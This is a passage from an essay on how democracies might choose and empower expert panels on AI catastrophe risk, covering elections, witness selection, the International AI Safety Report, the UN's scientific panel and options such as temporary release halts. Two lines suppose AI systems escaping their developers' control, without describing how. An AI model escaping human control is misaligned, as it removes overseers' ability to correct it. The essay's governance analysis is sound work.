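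Limited powers might suit narrower questions about AI. Specialists can test whether a model can break into a computer, and both sides could accept the result. A legislature could let these specialists block the release of any model that failed a published test. Jeffrey would count this as democracy, because the power would come from elected politicians. The legislature would also have to decide which failures were serious enough to block a release, since people who are good at testing models aren't necessarily good at judging how likely a failure is to lead to mass death.

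### Elections and witnesses

Elections may already do some of what epistocrats want. In *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, Landa and Pevnick argue that well-designed elections can put unusually competent people in charge. A representative is much more likely than an ordinary voter to change the outcome of a decision, and so has more reason to study it. Representatives who want to keep their jobs also have a reason to serve the public. These incentives should make almost any reasonably able person govern better, so people don't have to agree beforehand on who is wisest. Voters can also choose the more able candidates and, over several elections, remove those who perform badly. Landa and Pevnick emphasise that many existing democracies fall well short of the well-designed systems they describe.

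Their argument relies on voters judging governments by results, which is easier than judging policies. Voters can see whether there have been terrorist attacks, for example, without knowing how to prevent them. But the results of a policy on AI catastrophe may not appear for decades. If the specialists' 3% risk of extinction by 2100 is spread evenly over the century, it comes to less than 0.2% in each four-year term. Even if the specialists are right, a government that ignored the danger would almost certainly reach the next election without an extinction. A government that imposed strict safety rules would have to defend their cost without being able to point to a disaster it had prevented. Smaller AI accidents would give voters some results to judge, but perhaps too late to prevent a catastrophe.

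Elected politicians also have to decide whom to listen to. Suppose a parliamentary committee hears ten witnesses on AI extinction, and each gives the median estimate of their group in the tournament. With eight AI specialists and two superforecasters, the average estimate is about 2.5%. With two specialists and eight superforecasters, it is about 0.9%. If the committee relies on the average and supports a safety rule only when the risk is above 1%, the person who invites the witnesses determines whether it supports the rule.

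A citizens' assembly has the same difficulty. Its members are ordinary people, chosen by lot, who hear evidence and make recommendations. The lottery prevents organisers from choosing members for their opinions, but the organisers still choose the speakers and the reading. Kogelmann mentions a more radical proposal, the "enfranchisement lottery", in which randomly chosen citizens make the laws after exercises meant to make them competent. He exempts it from his criticism because it doesn't require anyone to find competent voters. But somebody has to design the exercises, and for AI that person would have to decide how much time to spend on the ways a system might escape human control, and how much on past technologies that people wrongly expected to be disastrous.

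Some philosophers would let voters choose society's goals and leave the means to officials. Voters could then decide how much risk to accept from AI, but the officials would have to choose whose estimate to compare with that limit.

Democracies also need to identify experts, but they have more chances to correct a bad choice than a system that gives a panel permanent powers. A legislature can call different witnesses next month, opposition parties can find their own, and voters can replace the legislators. This is a good reason to leave the final decision with elected politicians, though it is weaker if a mistake could be irreversible.

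### Two international bodies

Governments have already had to choose experts on AI for two international reports. The UK government commissioned the first, an early edition of what is now the International AI Safety Report, and Bengio chaired it. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reports that 75 experts contributed, including an advisory panel.

The other body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 to report every year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The table draws on these sources and on the UN's *FAQ* about the panel.

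| | International AI Safety Report (early edition) | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the experts | 30 countries, the EU and the UN nominated the advisory panel | People applied through an open call, the Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them |
| Fields | AI, with a focus on the safety of general-purpose systems | Technical AI research, applied AI and safety, policy, ethics and social impact |
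| Countries | More than 30 countries and international organisations | 37 countries, with no more than two members from any of them |
| Dissent | The authors point out areas of uncertainty, agreement and dissent | The panel must document disagreements, but publishes one report that its members broadly accept |
| Powers | None beyond advising governments | None beyond advising governments, and only on non-military AI |

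Developing countries wanted governments to have a larger part in nominating experts to the UN's AI panel, while richer countries opposed anything that might let governments influence it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Individuals ultimately applied, and the UN gave "due consideration" to governments' nominations. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a council of 40 countries alongside a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts, which would have separated representing countries from assessing the evidence. The panel's 40 members sit as individuals, but the UN chose them partly for geographical balance.

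More than 2,600 people applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and three UN bodies reviewed them, according to Guterres in *Statement by the Secretary-General*. Fewer than one in 60 got a place. The United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments (UNRIC, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*), and the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against (Desmarais, 2026). The American vote matters because so much AI development happens in the United States. The panel estimates that the country has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

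The UN's selection criteria cover expertise, academic discipline, gender, region and level of development, but not opinions about catastrophe or skill at forecasting. The UN could have met all of them by choosing 40 people who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, or 40 who thought the idea was absurd. This kind of diversity has other benefits, such as bringing in people who know how AI affects poorer countries, but it doesn't ensure that the panel reflects the range of expert opinion on the risk.

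Bengio has led both bodies. The UN panel's members elected him and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. His scientific work makes him an obvious choice, and his estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe doesn't mean he has imposed his view on anyone. But if the two bodies agree about the danger, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had a different leader.

UN panel members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could cause a conflict. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, and that the resolution creating the panel didn't say how the panel should set its rules of procedure. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reports close links between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses.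 Such links could encourage someone to play down the danger or exaggerate it, so they are a reason for openness rather than for adjusting the panel's conclusions.

The panel published its first report in July 2026, five months after its appointment. In it, the panel warned that AI's abilities are improving faster than methods for managing the risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". At the launch, Bengio said that science can't guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Someone who puts the risk at 0.38% and someone who puts it at 20% could both accept these statements. Cautious wording helps the panel's 40 members agree on a text, but it hides the disagreement that a minister most needs to understand.

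The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Readers can't tell from this who rejected which point, or why. The table of contents lists a section on gaps in the evidence but none on dissenting opinions.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for the UN, gives governments a larger role. They help to choose its questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, while scientists remain responsible for assessing the evidence. This gives governments a stake in the results, but each round of reports takes six or seven years, which is too slow for a field that changes as quickly as AI.

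### Choosing and using a panel

Organisers of a new panel could publish the selection rules before anyone applied, which would make it harder to change them later to admit a friend or exclude a critic. But the organisers would still choose the rules, and the published surveys already show which rules are likely to produce high or low estimates.

A lottery would further limit the discretion of those choosing the experts. They could draw equal numbers of names from lists of machine learning researchers, AI safety researchers, forecasters with good records and specialists in regulation. Nobody could then pick individuals for their opinions, but the choice of lists and the number of places for each would still affect the result.

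Each side could instead name its own experts. Worried and sceptical organisations might choose five members each and agree on another five. They wouldn't need to agree about who the best experts were, and each side could choose the people best able to explain its case. The 2023 adversarial collaboration also had equal numbers on each side, and it explained the disagreement well but hardly reduced it. But somebody has to decide which organisations represent each side, and members may feel obliged to defend the views of the organisations that chose them. The panel's votes would also mean little, because the organisers would have fixed the balance of views in advance.

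Equal numbers can also make a fringe view look respectable. A climate panel that reserved half its places for people who deny that humans are changing the climate would badly mislead the public, since the research review Anderson found contained no papers supporting their view.

The 2023 survey showed that neither worry nor doubt about AI catastrophe is a fringe position among AI researchers. A rule against fringe views is sensible, but the organisers must first decide whose views to count, because a view can be common in one group and almost absent from another. If they counted only the views of attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, they would exclude LeCun and most superforecasters.

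Publishing minority opinions, along with the number of members who hold each view, would reduce this problem. "Six of the 40 members think the risk is negligible, for these reasons" is more informative than a vague consensus or a debate between one person from each side. The panel could also separately publish estimates that members wrote down before they met. To stop a few members from dissenting just to get attention, the panel could require dissenters to answer the main objections to their view. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans its next annual report for May 2027, and could include minority opinions without changing its membership.

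The panel should normally advise rather than decide. Advisers don't claim a right to rule, so Estlund's objections have much less force against them. Advisers can still have great influence, especially when a minister compares their estimate with a fixed limit. But the minister can ask how they reached it and seek other advice, and answers to voters for the decision.

Advice may be too slow in an emergency. If tests showed that a new model was escaping its developer's control, a legislature might take months to respond. The legislature could give a group of expert testers the power to halt a release for 60 days, after which the halt would end unless the legislature renewed it. If the testers were wrong, the halt would delay the company's release by two months.

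Even the form of an expert body's power can favour one side. Brennan's council could strike down laws but not make them, so it could remove a harmful safety rule but couldn't stop a dangerous AI system. A body that could only halt AI systems would have the opposite limitation. Before giving experts either power, a legislature has to decide whether it is more worried about restricting AI too much or too little, and knowing how AI works isn't enough to decide that.
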